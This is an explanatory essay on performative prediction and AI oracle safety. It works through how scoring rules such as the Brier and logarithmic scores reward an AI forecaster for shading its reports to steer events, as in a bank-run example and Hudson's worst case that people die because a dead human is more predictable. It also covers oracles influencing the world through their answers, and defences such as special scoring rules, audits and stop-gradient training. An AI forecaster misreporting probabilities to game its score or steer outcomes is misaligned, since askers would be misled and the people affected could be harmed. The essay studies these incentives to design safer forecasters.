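# How the Format of a Question Affects the Safety and Reliability of AI Forecasters

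## Forecasts that are scored and forecasts that change events

An AI forecaster is an AI system that estimates the probability of future events, such as a bank failing, an epidemic spreading, or a software update breaking something. People ask for these estimates so they can act on them, and their actions sometimes change the event. If a newspaper publishes a high probability that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. The forecast would then have helped cause the failure it predicted, but its accuracy score would be the same as if the bank had failed for unrelated reasons.

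The asker is the person or institution that asks the question, reads the answer and may act on it. The predictor is the AI system or human expert that gives the forecast. The asker often knows little about how the predictor works internally, but chooses the question. That choice affects both what the predictor could gain by steering events and how much the asker learns from an honest answer.

Software can use a forecast before any person reads it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and a separate software layer checks a predictor's estimate of the consequences against safety thresholds before permitting the installation. People also read AI forecasts about themselves, as 201 participants did in an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026).

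### Why honesty pays when the forecast has no influence

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A binary question has exactly two possible outcomes, so the forecast needs only one number, p, and the other outcome gets 1 − p. A single event cannot show whether 70% was the right probability, so evaluators score forecasters over many questions with a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the forecast and the outcome.

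The useful scoring rules are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition, in which a rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Two such rules are the most widely used in practice. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic rule is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, though some authors flip the sign. A 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Among the public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to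 *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

A few lines of algebra show why the Brier score makes honesty pay. Let q be the true probability of the event. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecast p appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else. Under the logarithmic rule the expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. (A forecaster who does not know q puts in a best estimate, and the same reasoning applies.)

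Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by announcing 100%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which meteorologists use to compare a forecast with a reference such as the long-run average, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

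The second term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event with a probability of 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. Even a perfect forecaster incurs this penalty on average. So does one who always quotes the long-run frequency of an event, which is why the weather study *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses it as the benchmark. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the same split for proper scoring rules in general, with the expected penalty equal to a measure of the forecaster's error plus a measure of the uncertainty in the event. For the logarithmic rule, the measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the measure of uncertainty is the entropy.

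When two forecasters answer the same questions and neither influences the outcomes, the uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels when their scores are compared. This is why most of the literature on scoring can ignore it.

### When the forecast moves the event

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. Forecasts like this are self-fulfilling, but others are self-defeating, as when a warning of a severe epidemic persuades people to stay at home and so keeps the epidemic small. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats every prediction about people as performative. That is surely too strong for a forecast nobody reads, but traffic,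 crime, share prices and elections all provide ordinary examples of performative prediction.

A predictor can change the events it predicts without any intent to do so. In the *Faith in AI* experiment, participants faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds, and after each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to the AI, whose method of predicting stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figure would have concluded that the AI was getting better.

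A predictor that does pursue its score is a harder problem, and the two-term formula shows why. If the true probability depends on the forecast, write it as q = f(p). The expected Brier penalty becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

and now the forecast can shrink the second term as well as the first. Perdomo and colleagues work through a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. With convenient numbers in their example, q = 0.6 + 0.2p. A forecast of 75% comes out exactly right, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75, and its expected penalty is 0.1875. But a forecast of about 83% raises the true probability to about 77%, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.183. The predictor has overstated the probability by almost seven percentage points and improved its score.

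The gain from shading is small here, but a forecaster almost always has some incentive to do it. Near an accurate forecast, the score lost to a misreport grows with the square of its size, while the score gained by making the outcome more certain grows in direct proportion to it. A small enough misreport therefore raises the score unless small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome, the true probability is exactly one half, or the accurate forecast is already 0 or 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single accurate forecast in which some other report scores better. It also proves that, under fairly mild conditions on how the world responds to the forecast, the best-scoring report almost never matches the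 probability it produces, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Hudson (2024) argues in *Joint Scoring Rules* that because accuracy scores favour extreme, predictable distributions, a predictor with influence has an incentive to make the world more predictable, whatever the effect on inflation, crime or health. In Hudson's worst case people die, because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The scoring rule does not penalise this outcome, although the algebra does not imply that it is likely.

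### Fixed points and the bank run

A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the true probability once the forecast p is published. Economists once seriously disputed whether such forecasts exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with a theorem from topology. For a binary question, the argument can be shown on a graph of the true probability against the published forecast, both running from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal and the forecast is therefore accurate.

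Jumps in how people respond to a forecast do matter, because they can leave the predictor with no correct forecast to publish. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example of an epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always works, and without it infections always spread. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many.

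More often the trouble is that several numbers would be right. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after publication is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the fixed points. Putting other forecasts into the formula, and the results into the expected Brier penalty, gives these figures:

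| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The fixed point at 60% is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 30%, the true probability becomes 24.6%. If it then publishes 24.6%, the probability drops again, and with repeated corrections the forecast settles at 10%. If the first forecast is anywhere above 60%, it settles at 90%.

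If the predictor had to choose among the fixed points, the Brier score would rule out 60% and leave a tie between 10% and 90%, although the difference matters to the bank's customers. A predictor free to publish any number does better still by announcing that a run is certain, which produces a run with a probability of 94.6% and gives the lowest expected penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the best report is about 97%, still near the high end. This calculation includes no preference for bank runs. High forecasts score best because of how these readers respond, and with a different response curve low forecasts could have scored best.

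How serious these problems can get depends on how strongly the forecast influences events. The strength of influence, L, is the most the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast (a Lipschitz constant). When L is below 1, reactions to the forecast damp out and there is exactly one fixed point. In the bank example, L is about 1.25, which allows three fixed points. In the coin example, L is only 0.2 and the single fixed point is 75%, yet the best-scoring forecast was eight points away from it. Weak influence therefore leaves only one accurate forecast, but a forecaster can still have a reason to shade its answer away from it.

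A forecast can also be at a fixed point without being informative. Perdomo shows that a forecaster that may randomise can efficiently find well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, even when the world's response has jumps. But Perdomo also constructs cases in which such forecasts are perfectly calibrated and explain none of the variation in events. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is more concerned with how a predictor chooses among several fixed points. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, her investors also read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. The predictor's answer then sets the startup's chance of success, although her question gives no basis for choosing among the three numbers.

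### An AI that only answers questions

These puzzles matter for AI safety because one long-standing proposal is to build powerful systems, called oracles, that only answer questions. The hope is that a system with no other way to act has little opportunity to do harm. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that even an oracle sealed in a perfect box with a single output channel can affect the world through its answers. They assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system that seeks release and has at least one answer available that would secure it. The bank run requires much weaker assumptions, because a predictor that pursues only its accuracy score already has a reason to prefer one future to another.

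It is less obvious that a trained model would pursue its score in this way. Ordinary training compares a forecast with a recorded outcome and nudges the model towards the outcome, which it treats as given. Nothing in that update measures how the forecast might have changed what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training of this sort, repeated as the world responds to each new forecast, leads under suitable conditions to fixed points and not to the best-scoring report. Hudson names four routes by which a model could come to exploit its influence all the same:

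1. The model may carry out a search. If it compares possible forecasts by their expected scores, whether by design or because it learned to, the comparison can take in each forecast's own effects.
2. Selection may act on whole models. Developers who keep the best scorer out of many, or customers who buy it, may end up favouring a model whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable.
3. The model may generalise that way. It trains only on historical data, and then works in a setting where it knows that it can influence the outcome.
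4. Developers may one day build powerful models by a process other than gradient-based updating, the step-by-step nudging just described. Whatever reassurance that process offers would then lapse.

The historical-data route is difficult to rule out by testing. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes consider a predictor whose training data contain no case in which its forecast affected the outcome. One model might learn to predict what will happen once people have read its forecast, and another might learn to predict what would happen if it made no forecast. Both give the same answers on every training example and differ only when someone starts to act on their forecasts. Training on past data alone therefore does not determine which kind of predictor a model becomes, and an asker cannot tell which kind is in use from its scores on past events.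 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further, arguing that an asker who knows only that a model learned by making predictions cannot use it safely, because it might behave in any way at all on inputs unlike its training data.

Scientist AI is a research programme that tries to close this gap at the training stage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the plan, which includes avoiding self-fulfilling predictions among its aims, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalise it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data. Developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after someone acts on its forecasts. The researchers argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, that predictors which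 make such errors are rare, and that this kind of training gives no signal that favours them. On those premises, they prove that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is small. The proof is useful, but it depends mostly on the rarity premise, which they have argued for without measuring it in a working system.

Even if the predictor has no stake in the outcome, the bank example still has three fixed points, forecasts that would each be accurate once announced, and one must be chosen. Bengio and colleagues propose making this choice with ordinary software around the predictor. The software selects a consistent forecast using explicit criteria that people can audit, or the forecast closest to being consistent if none is. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the predictor report a set of probabilities determined by a rule specified in advance. In both proposals, the form of the answer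 is part of the safety design.

### What the asker can change

Someone who cannot retrain a predictor can still rewrite the question, starting with the number of possible outcomes. "Will there be a run on this bank?" has two outcomes, while "Will the bank carry on, merge, need a rescue or collapse?" has four and gives the asker more information. The number of outcomes also affects the predictor's incentives. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, but that this is not possible with three or more.

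The asker also decides how precise the answer can be. A predictor might report a probability, such as 37%, or choose from low, medium and high. A coarser scale gives the predictor fewer possible answers it could use to steer readers, but it also gives readers less information.

A question can also be conditional, asking what will happen if someone takes a stated action or a stated event occurs. For example, it might ask how likely a bank run is if the central bank lends the bank money. A forecast usually changes events by changing what people do, so fixing the action in the question can prevent the forecast from affecting the outcome in this way. But Hudson warns that conditional questions give the predictor another way to change events. It may misreport what one action would lead to so that the asker picks a different action with a more predictable result.

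The number and order of the questions can also matter. Someone worried about ten banks can ask one question about the whole system or a separate question about each bank, and can wait for each outcome before asking the next question or collect all the answers at once. If the predictor is myopic, choosing each answer only for the score on that answer, the order gives it nothing extra to exploit. Otherwise, it could use an early answer to make later questions easier. For example, a forecast that causes the first bank to fail might make the fate of the other nine much easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes think many training procedures may well produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions which steer the world place new responsibilities on the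 people who develop, deploy and regulate these systems. One such responsibility is deciding which questions to ask and in what order, which a deployer can do without access to the model's internals.

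## Why two outcomes are easier to make safe than three

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's influence on the event is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the asker likes when the question has two outcomes, but not when it has three or more. Even with two outcomes, this guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because it needs a very unusual scoring rule and because the predictor may still choose an accurate forecast for its effect on events.

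### How far the best-scoring report strays

Suppose that an event has a probability of 80% if a forecaster announces 80%, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by a fifth of a point. Writing p* for the fixed point and a for the slope of the response,

f(p) = p* + a(p − p*), with p* = 0.8 and a = 0.2.

The expected Brier penalty is 0.64 − 1.08p + 0.6p², which is lowest at p = 0.90. Announcing 90% makes the true probability 82%, so the best-scoring report is wrong by eight percentage points. Its penalty is 0.154, only slightly lower than the 0.160 for the accurate forecast of 80%, but a predictor that maximises its score will still report 90%.

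What sets the size of the error is easier to see with a general description of proper scoring rules. From here on higher scores are better, so the Brier score becomes −(p − y)². Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when p is the true probability. For the Brier score G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at one half. Gneiting and Raftery showed that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve G, meaning one that bends upwards everywhere. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, the expected score is

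S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G′ is the slope of the curve. This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so when q is fixed the forecaster does best by reporting q.

When the forecast has influence, q is f(p), and the line and the point where one reads it move together. The expected score then changes with the report at the rate

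G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The part with G″, which measures how sharply the curve bends, is the pull towards accuracy. The part with f′ is the reward for steering, and it depends on how far the event responds and how much the score improves when the event becomes more likely. At the best report, unless that report is 0 or 1, the two cancel, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − ½, so the error in the example is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, as before. An accurate report between 0 and 1 can score best only if the right-hand side is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a response curve drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, the probability of this happening at a fixed point is zero.

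The slope of f never exceeds L, the strength of influence, so the error is at most L times the largest value of |G′/G″|. For the Brier score this limit is L/2, or ten percentage points when L = 0.2. The error reaches ten points when the fixed point is 87.5%, because the best report is then 100% and the true probability is 90%. For the logarithmic rule the limit is smaller, about 0.22L, or 4.5 points for the same L.

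The report's distance from the fixed point is separate from its error. When L is below 1, this distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the example, that is 0.08/0.8 = 0.10, exactly the gap between 90% and 80%. As L approaches 1, the limit becomes too large to be useful. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in their appendix where the response is f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80%, and a constant 80% beyond that. The only fixed point is 80%, but the best report under the Brier score is 0, which brings the true probability down to 2.4%. Someone who checked the forecast against events would find it nearly right, even though forecasting 0 instead of 80% had made a likely event rare.

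### A scoring rule for yes-or-no questions

The error formula shows that the asker can reduce the error by choosing a curve that bends very sharply compared with its slope. An exponential curve works: if G(p) = exp(Kp) for some positive K, then G′ is K exp(Kp) and G″ is K² exp(Kp), so G′/G″ is 1/K at every probability. The error can therefore never exceed L/K, and the asker can make it as small as they want by increasing K.

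The asker needs K = 20 to hold the error to one percentage point when L = 0.2. In the running example, the best report is then 81.25% and the true probability is 80.25%. Keeping the report within one percentage point of the fixed point requires K = 25.

The asker needs only an upper limit on the slope of the response curve to use this rule, not the curve itself. This requirement is modest for most forecasts, but some common ways of acting on a forecast make it impossible to meet. For example, if a regulator steps in whenever the forecast passes 50%, the true probability jumps at that threshold, so no finite L limits the slope and the guarantee no longer holds.

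### What the guarantee costs

Under the exponential rule, a forecaster scores exp(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and exp(Kp)(1 − Kp) if it does not. With K = 20, a report of 25% gains about 2,400 points or loses about 600. A report of 75% gains about 20 million or loses about 46 million. A small misreport lowers the expected score by an amount proportional to G″. That amount is about 22,000 times as large (a factor of exp(10)) when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%.

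Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as a serious practical defect. A model trained on such a score might learn to be careful about probabilities near two thirds but not about those near one half. Nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents for accuracy near one half.

The stakes can vary less than they do under the exponential rule without changing the error limit. Adding a falling exponential to the rising one gives the symmetric curve G(p) = cosh(K(p − ½)), for which |G′/G″| also never exceeds 1/K. The stakes are then equal at 25% and 75%, though still 74 times higher there than at 50%.

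| Scoring rule | Best report in the 80% example | True probability that follows | Largest error when L = 0.2 | Cost of a small misreport at 75% relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 90% | 82% | 10 points | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 85.5% | 81.1% | 4.5 points | 1.3 |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 81.25% | 80.25% | 1 point | 148 |
| Symmetric exponential, K = 20 | 81.25% | 80.25% | 1 point | 74 |

Some unevenness is unavoidable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a proper rule keeps the error below a given size for every response of strength L, the penalty for a fixed small misreport must vary across probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This is true even between 25% and 75%. The proof establishes the exponential growth but not the figure of 22,000. With L = 0.2, it requires no variation in that middle range at a permitted error of one point.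 It starts to require some below about a quarter of a point, and the minimum factor reaches about 160 at a tenth of a point. A milder rule than those in the table may therefore exist for the accuracy most askers need.

Rare disasters pose a further difficulty because the guarantee limits only the absolute error, and an error of one percentage point is large when the risk is 1%. With a fixed point of 1% and the same slope of 0.2, the best report under the exponential rule with K = 20 is 2.25%, when the true risk is 1.25%. Under the Brier score, the best report is 0 when the true risk is 0.8%, so the forecaster tells the asker that the disaster is impossible. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty for false certainty is unlimited, never makes 0 the best report, but its best report is still only about 0.4% when the true risk is about 0.9%.

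### Why three outcomes are different

With three outcomes, a forecast is three probabilities that add up to 1, or a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty in one outcome. The curve G becomes a bowl over the triangle, and the score of a report is the height of a flat sheet that touches the bowl at that report. Contour lines on the bowl connect forecasts that would earn the same expected score if they were accurate.

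The probabilities on a binary question can move only along a line. A misreport and the change it causes in the true probability both lie on that line, so if the scoring curve bends sharply enough, the penalty for any misreport outweighs the gain. With three outcomes, the possible probabilities form a triangle, and a predictor can misreport along a contour of the scoring surface while its report shifts the true probabilities uphill, at right angles to the contour.

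Suppose that if a forecaster publishes a 60% chance that a bank will carry on as before, a 20% chance that it will merge and a 20% chance that it will collapse, those are the true probabilities. If the forecaster shifts some probability from merger to collapse, supervisors become alarmed and support the bank, which makes it more likely to carry on. If the strength of this influence is 0.2, the best report under the Brier score is 61.1% for carrying on, 14.6% for a merger and 24.3% for a collapse, while the true probabilities become 61.1%, 19.4% and 19.4%. The forecaster gives the correct probability of carrying on, but overstates the probability of collapse and understates that of a merger. These errors lower its score slightly, but it gains more from the greater certainty that the bank will carry on.

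No choice of bowl can make the penalty for such sideways misreports arbitrarily large relative to the reward for steering. On a binary question, the asker needs a curve with a high ratio of bending to slope, and an exponential curve can have any ratio. For a move along a contour, the corresponding ratio is the contour's curvature, which is limited by the size of the triangle. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a circle around the centre of the triangle and take the point on it where the bowl is highest. The contour through that point encloses the circle and touches it there, so near that point it cannot curve much more sharply than the circle. Making the bowl steeper does not help, because it raises the reward for steering and the penalty for the misreport in the same proportion.

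The rest of the proof places a response curve on this stretch. The fixed point lies just inside the contour, and the further a report moves sideways, the further uphill the true probabilities move. A report within the permitted error can raise them at most to the contour, while one twice as far out raises them beyond it. Because the contour is nearly straight here, the second report loses less score through its inaccuracy than it gains from moving the probabilities uphill, so it scores better than every report within the permitted error. The construction works for any proper rule.

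The theorem gives a lower bound on the error, and this bound grows in proportion to L, at least while L is small. When L = 0.2, the bound is about 0.0025, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported point and the true one, so the theorem does not exclude a three-outcome rule that limits the error to 0.01. The ordinary quadratic rule guarantees only 0.163 at the same L, so the best possible guarantee lies somewhere between 0.0025 and 0.163. Splitting a three-way question into yes-or-no questions may not restore the binary guarantee, because the answer to one question may influence the outcomes of the others.

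### Ordinary scoring rules show no clear binary advantage

These theorems concern the best possible rule. Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with a commonly used one, the Brier score. For binary questions, they varied the slope and the fixed point of a straight-line response. The largest errors matched the L/2 limit exactly for slopes up to one half. For steeper slopes, the largest error fell, because a response close to f(p) = p makes almost any report come true.

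For questions with five outcomes, they drew 1,000 linear responses at random and searched for the best-scoring report in each. They abandoned 52 searches that ran for more than two minutes, which left 948 cases. The mean error was 0.100, and the middle half of the cases fell between 0.042 and 0.138. These are again straight-line distances, so an error of 0.100 could mean overstating one outcome by nine percentage points and understating each of the other four by about two. On the same measure, the eight-point error in the binary example is 0.113.

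The influence in these random cases was fairly strong, with an average L of about 0.56, calculated from the published figures. L correlated only moderately with the size of the error, at 0.31. The error also tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from an even split between the five outcomes, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.41.

The researchers thought misprediction with five outcomes looked "similarly problematic" to misprediction with two. They did not match the two sets of cases for strength of influence, so this is an impression rather than a measured comparison. Still, it gives an asker who uses the Brier score little reason to expect protection from a yes-or-no format alone. The binary format helps because it makes a special scoring rule possible. Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses a logarithmic score, do not use such a rule.

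### Which accurate forecast scores best

Even if a rule removed every error, it would still reward some accurate forecasts more than others, because the expected score at a fixed point p is G(p). With two outcomes, the middle one of any three fixed points scores worse than at least one of the others, because G bends upwards. With more than two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is likewise never a mixture of the others. The asker cannot make all fixed points score the same, because that would require a flat G, and a rule with a flat G is not strictly proper.

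A symmetric rule, such as the Brier or the logarithmic score, favours the fixed point furthest from one half. With an asymmetric rule, the asker can choose to favour the highest or the lowest fixed point. A rule built on exp(Kp), which increases with p, favours the highest, while one built on exp(−Kp), which decreases with p, favours the lowest. Both limit the error to L/K. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, the Brier score left the fixed points of 10% and 90% tied, but a rule built on exp(−Kp) would favour 10%.

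The falling curve gives the predictor a strong incentive to make the event less likely, which seems useful when everyone wants to avoid that event. The curve also bends most sharply near zero, so accuracy affects the score most when the risk is small. But this incentive is unrelated to informing anyone, and it would also apply to any other influence the predictor had. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as a drawback even when the forecasts are accurate, and they leave open how much effort such a system would put into increasing its influence. For many questions, people also don't agree on which outcome is bad. In an election forecast, for example, choosing between the rising and falling curves means choosing which candidate the predictor has an incentive to help.

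### Audits and repeated cases

Other proposals keep the yes-or-no question and change how the forecaster is rewarded. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit, in which the forecaster risks a penalty that grows with the forecast's distance from the true probability. The paper studies two ways a forecast can influence that probability. In the "drift" model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the 80% example. In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

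Chan proves that in both models, under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, the original probability is the best report only when it is 0, one half or 1. Making the audit more severe doesn't change this, because for a small enough misreport, the gain from steering exceeds both the loss of accuracy and the expected audit penalty.

For the Brier score with drift, Chan's formula for the best report, as long as it lies between 0 and 1, is

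p + a(2p − 1)/(m + 2 − 4a),

where p is the original probability, a is the strength of the drift and m is the severity of the audit. With p = 0.8 and a = 0.2, no audit gives the familiar 90%. An audit with m = 2 brings the best report down to 83.75%, and one with m = 10 to about 81.1%. The choice between standard scoring rules matters too, but it depends on how people respond. In Chan's numerical tests the Brier score came closer to honesty than the logarithmic rule under reversion, and under drift no rule was closest for every probability.

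Chan proposes dropping the score, paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audit. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from steering and avoids the penalty by reporting honestly. This resembles a salary with the threat of an investigation, and it could work for a financial institution whose documents a court can demand. Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The auditor also has to know the true probability, or at least recognise a misreport, and someone who can do that may have little need for the forecast.

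The reversion model has another problem. Chan counts a forecast in this model as honest if it matches the probability of the event before anyone reads the forecast. If that probability is 90%, announcing 90% lowers the true probability to about 64%. The forecaster would pass the audit even though its forecast would be about 26 points too high once people had acted on it.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* takes the reward for certainty out of the score. Its starting point is a proof that, with no limit on how people respond, no ordinary scoring rule makes an accurate forecast score best in every case, apart from a constant rule that pays the same whatever happens. The way round this is to observe several outcomes under the same forecast. From these the asker can estimate the variance, the part of the expected Brier penalty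 that rewards certainty, and subtract it. If the event happens in a fraction h of n cases, the penalty for a forecast p is

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

A forecast of 70% followed by eight events in ten cases gets a penalty estimate of 0.010 − 0.018 = −0.008. A single estimate can be noisy, and even negative, but its average is exactly the squared error. A predictor that minimises the expected penalty therefore reports a fixed point whenever one exists. Every fixed point earns the same score, so the score gives the predictor no incentive to favour one future over another.

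The method also works for questions with more than two outcomes, and for quantities such as temperatures or prices. However, it needs at least two observed results for the same forecast, which a hospital has when it gives one forecast for many similar patients. A newspaper that asks about a run on one particular bank gets only one result.

### Training without a reward for steering

Scoring rules and audits are meant to restrain a predictor that already takes its influence on the outcome into account. The alternative is to train the predictor to ignore that influence. The expected score changes with the report p at the rate G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p), and only the second term rewards steering the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson examine a training technique, called a stop-gradient, that leaves this term out. It treats the true probability f(p) as a constant when calculating how to adjust the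 forecast, even though the forecast affects it.

The remaining term, G″(p)(f(p) − p), is zero only at a fixed point for the usual scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of outcomes. Having three outcomes instead of two therefore makes no difference here, although it matters a great deal for a predictor that maximises its score. The Brier or logarithmic score is sufficient.

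This kind of training can settle only on forecasts that are performatively stable, a term from Perdomo and colleagues. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would score better against the probability it produces. In the 80% example, a forecast of 90% is not stable because it produces a true probability of 82%, and a forecast of 82% would score better if the probability stayed there. Publishing 82% produces a probability of 80.4%, publishing 80.4% produces 80.08%, and the forecasts converge to 80%. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are the same as the fixed points.

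This correction works from any starting point if L is below 1. For stronger influence, Treutlein and Hudson prove that small training steps on a binary question still converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it and the slope of the response there is less than 1. The corresponding proof for more outcomes needs a stricter condition. If there are several fixed points, the starting point and the details of training determine which one the predictor reaches. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than letting the predictor choose by score, because no part of the process searches for the future with the best score. But the asker can't control which fixed point the predictor reaches, and training could still settle on a harmful one.

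Treutlein and Hudson also find that if the published forecast is a weighted average of many forecasters' predictions, and each forecaster earns a separate score, the limit on each forecaster's error shrinks in proportion to their weight. With the Brier score, L = 0.2 and a hundred equally weighted forecasters, this limit falls from ten percentage points to a tenth of a point. The result assumes that each forecaster acts alone, which would be doubtful for a hundred copies of one AI model.

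The safety of a stop-gradient depends on training details that an asker may never see. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has a stop-gradient built in, but reinforcement learning may not. In the methods that Treutlein and Hudson discuss, the software tries different forecasts and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. If the scores come from live events that the forecasts influenced, training again rewards steering. Developers can also bring back this reward by searching over training settings and keeping those that earn the best total score on live questions, even if every training run uses a stop-gradient.

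## Splitting one large question into several small ones

Someone with a three-outcome question can try to get the protection of the yes-or-no format by splitting it into several yes-or-no questions. This works only if the predictor chooses each answer to maximize its score on that question alone. A predictor that tries to maximize its total score has at least as strong an incentive to steer events as it had before the split, and a stronger one under some scoring rules.

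### Two ways to cut a question

An accurate forecast for the bank is 60% that it carries on as before, 20% that it merges and 20% that it collapses. The asker could pose a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome. The honest answers would be the same three probabilities, but a forecaster's answers to separate questions could add up to something other than 100%, so the asker has to require that they add up to 100%.

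The other way is to ask about the outcomes in sequence. The asker first asks "Will the bank carry on?" and then "If it does not carry on, will it merge?" The honest answers are 60% and 50%. Multiplying the 40% chance that the bank does not carry on by 50% gives 20% for a merger and leaves 20% for a collapse, which matches the original forecast. Two answers are enough here, and the forecast they produce always adds up to 100%. But if the bank carries on, the asker cannot score the merger question.

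### Why the total score changes nothing

Suppose one predictor answers all three "this outcome or not" questions, giving p₁ for carrying on, p₂ for a merger and p₃ for a collapse. If the bank merges, the squared errors on the three questions add up to

p₁² + (1 − p₂)² + p₃² = 1 − 2p₂ + (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²).

The right-hand side is the standard quadratic penalty for a three-outcome forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues flip the sign and drop the constant to write it as a score, 2p₂ − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²). The same algebra holds for the other two outcomes. A predictor that minimises its total squared error over the three small questions therefore minimises the same penalty as on the large one.

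The logarithmic score has the same property along the sequence. Let a be the answer to "Will the bank carry on?" and b the answer to the merger question. The penalties in each case are

- carries on: −log a
- merges: −log(1 − a) − log b = −log[(1 − a)b]
- collapses: −log(1 − a) − log(1 − b) = −log[(1 − a)(1 − b)].

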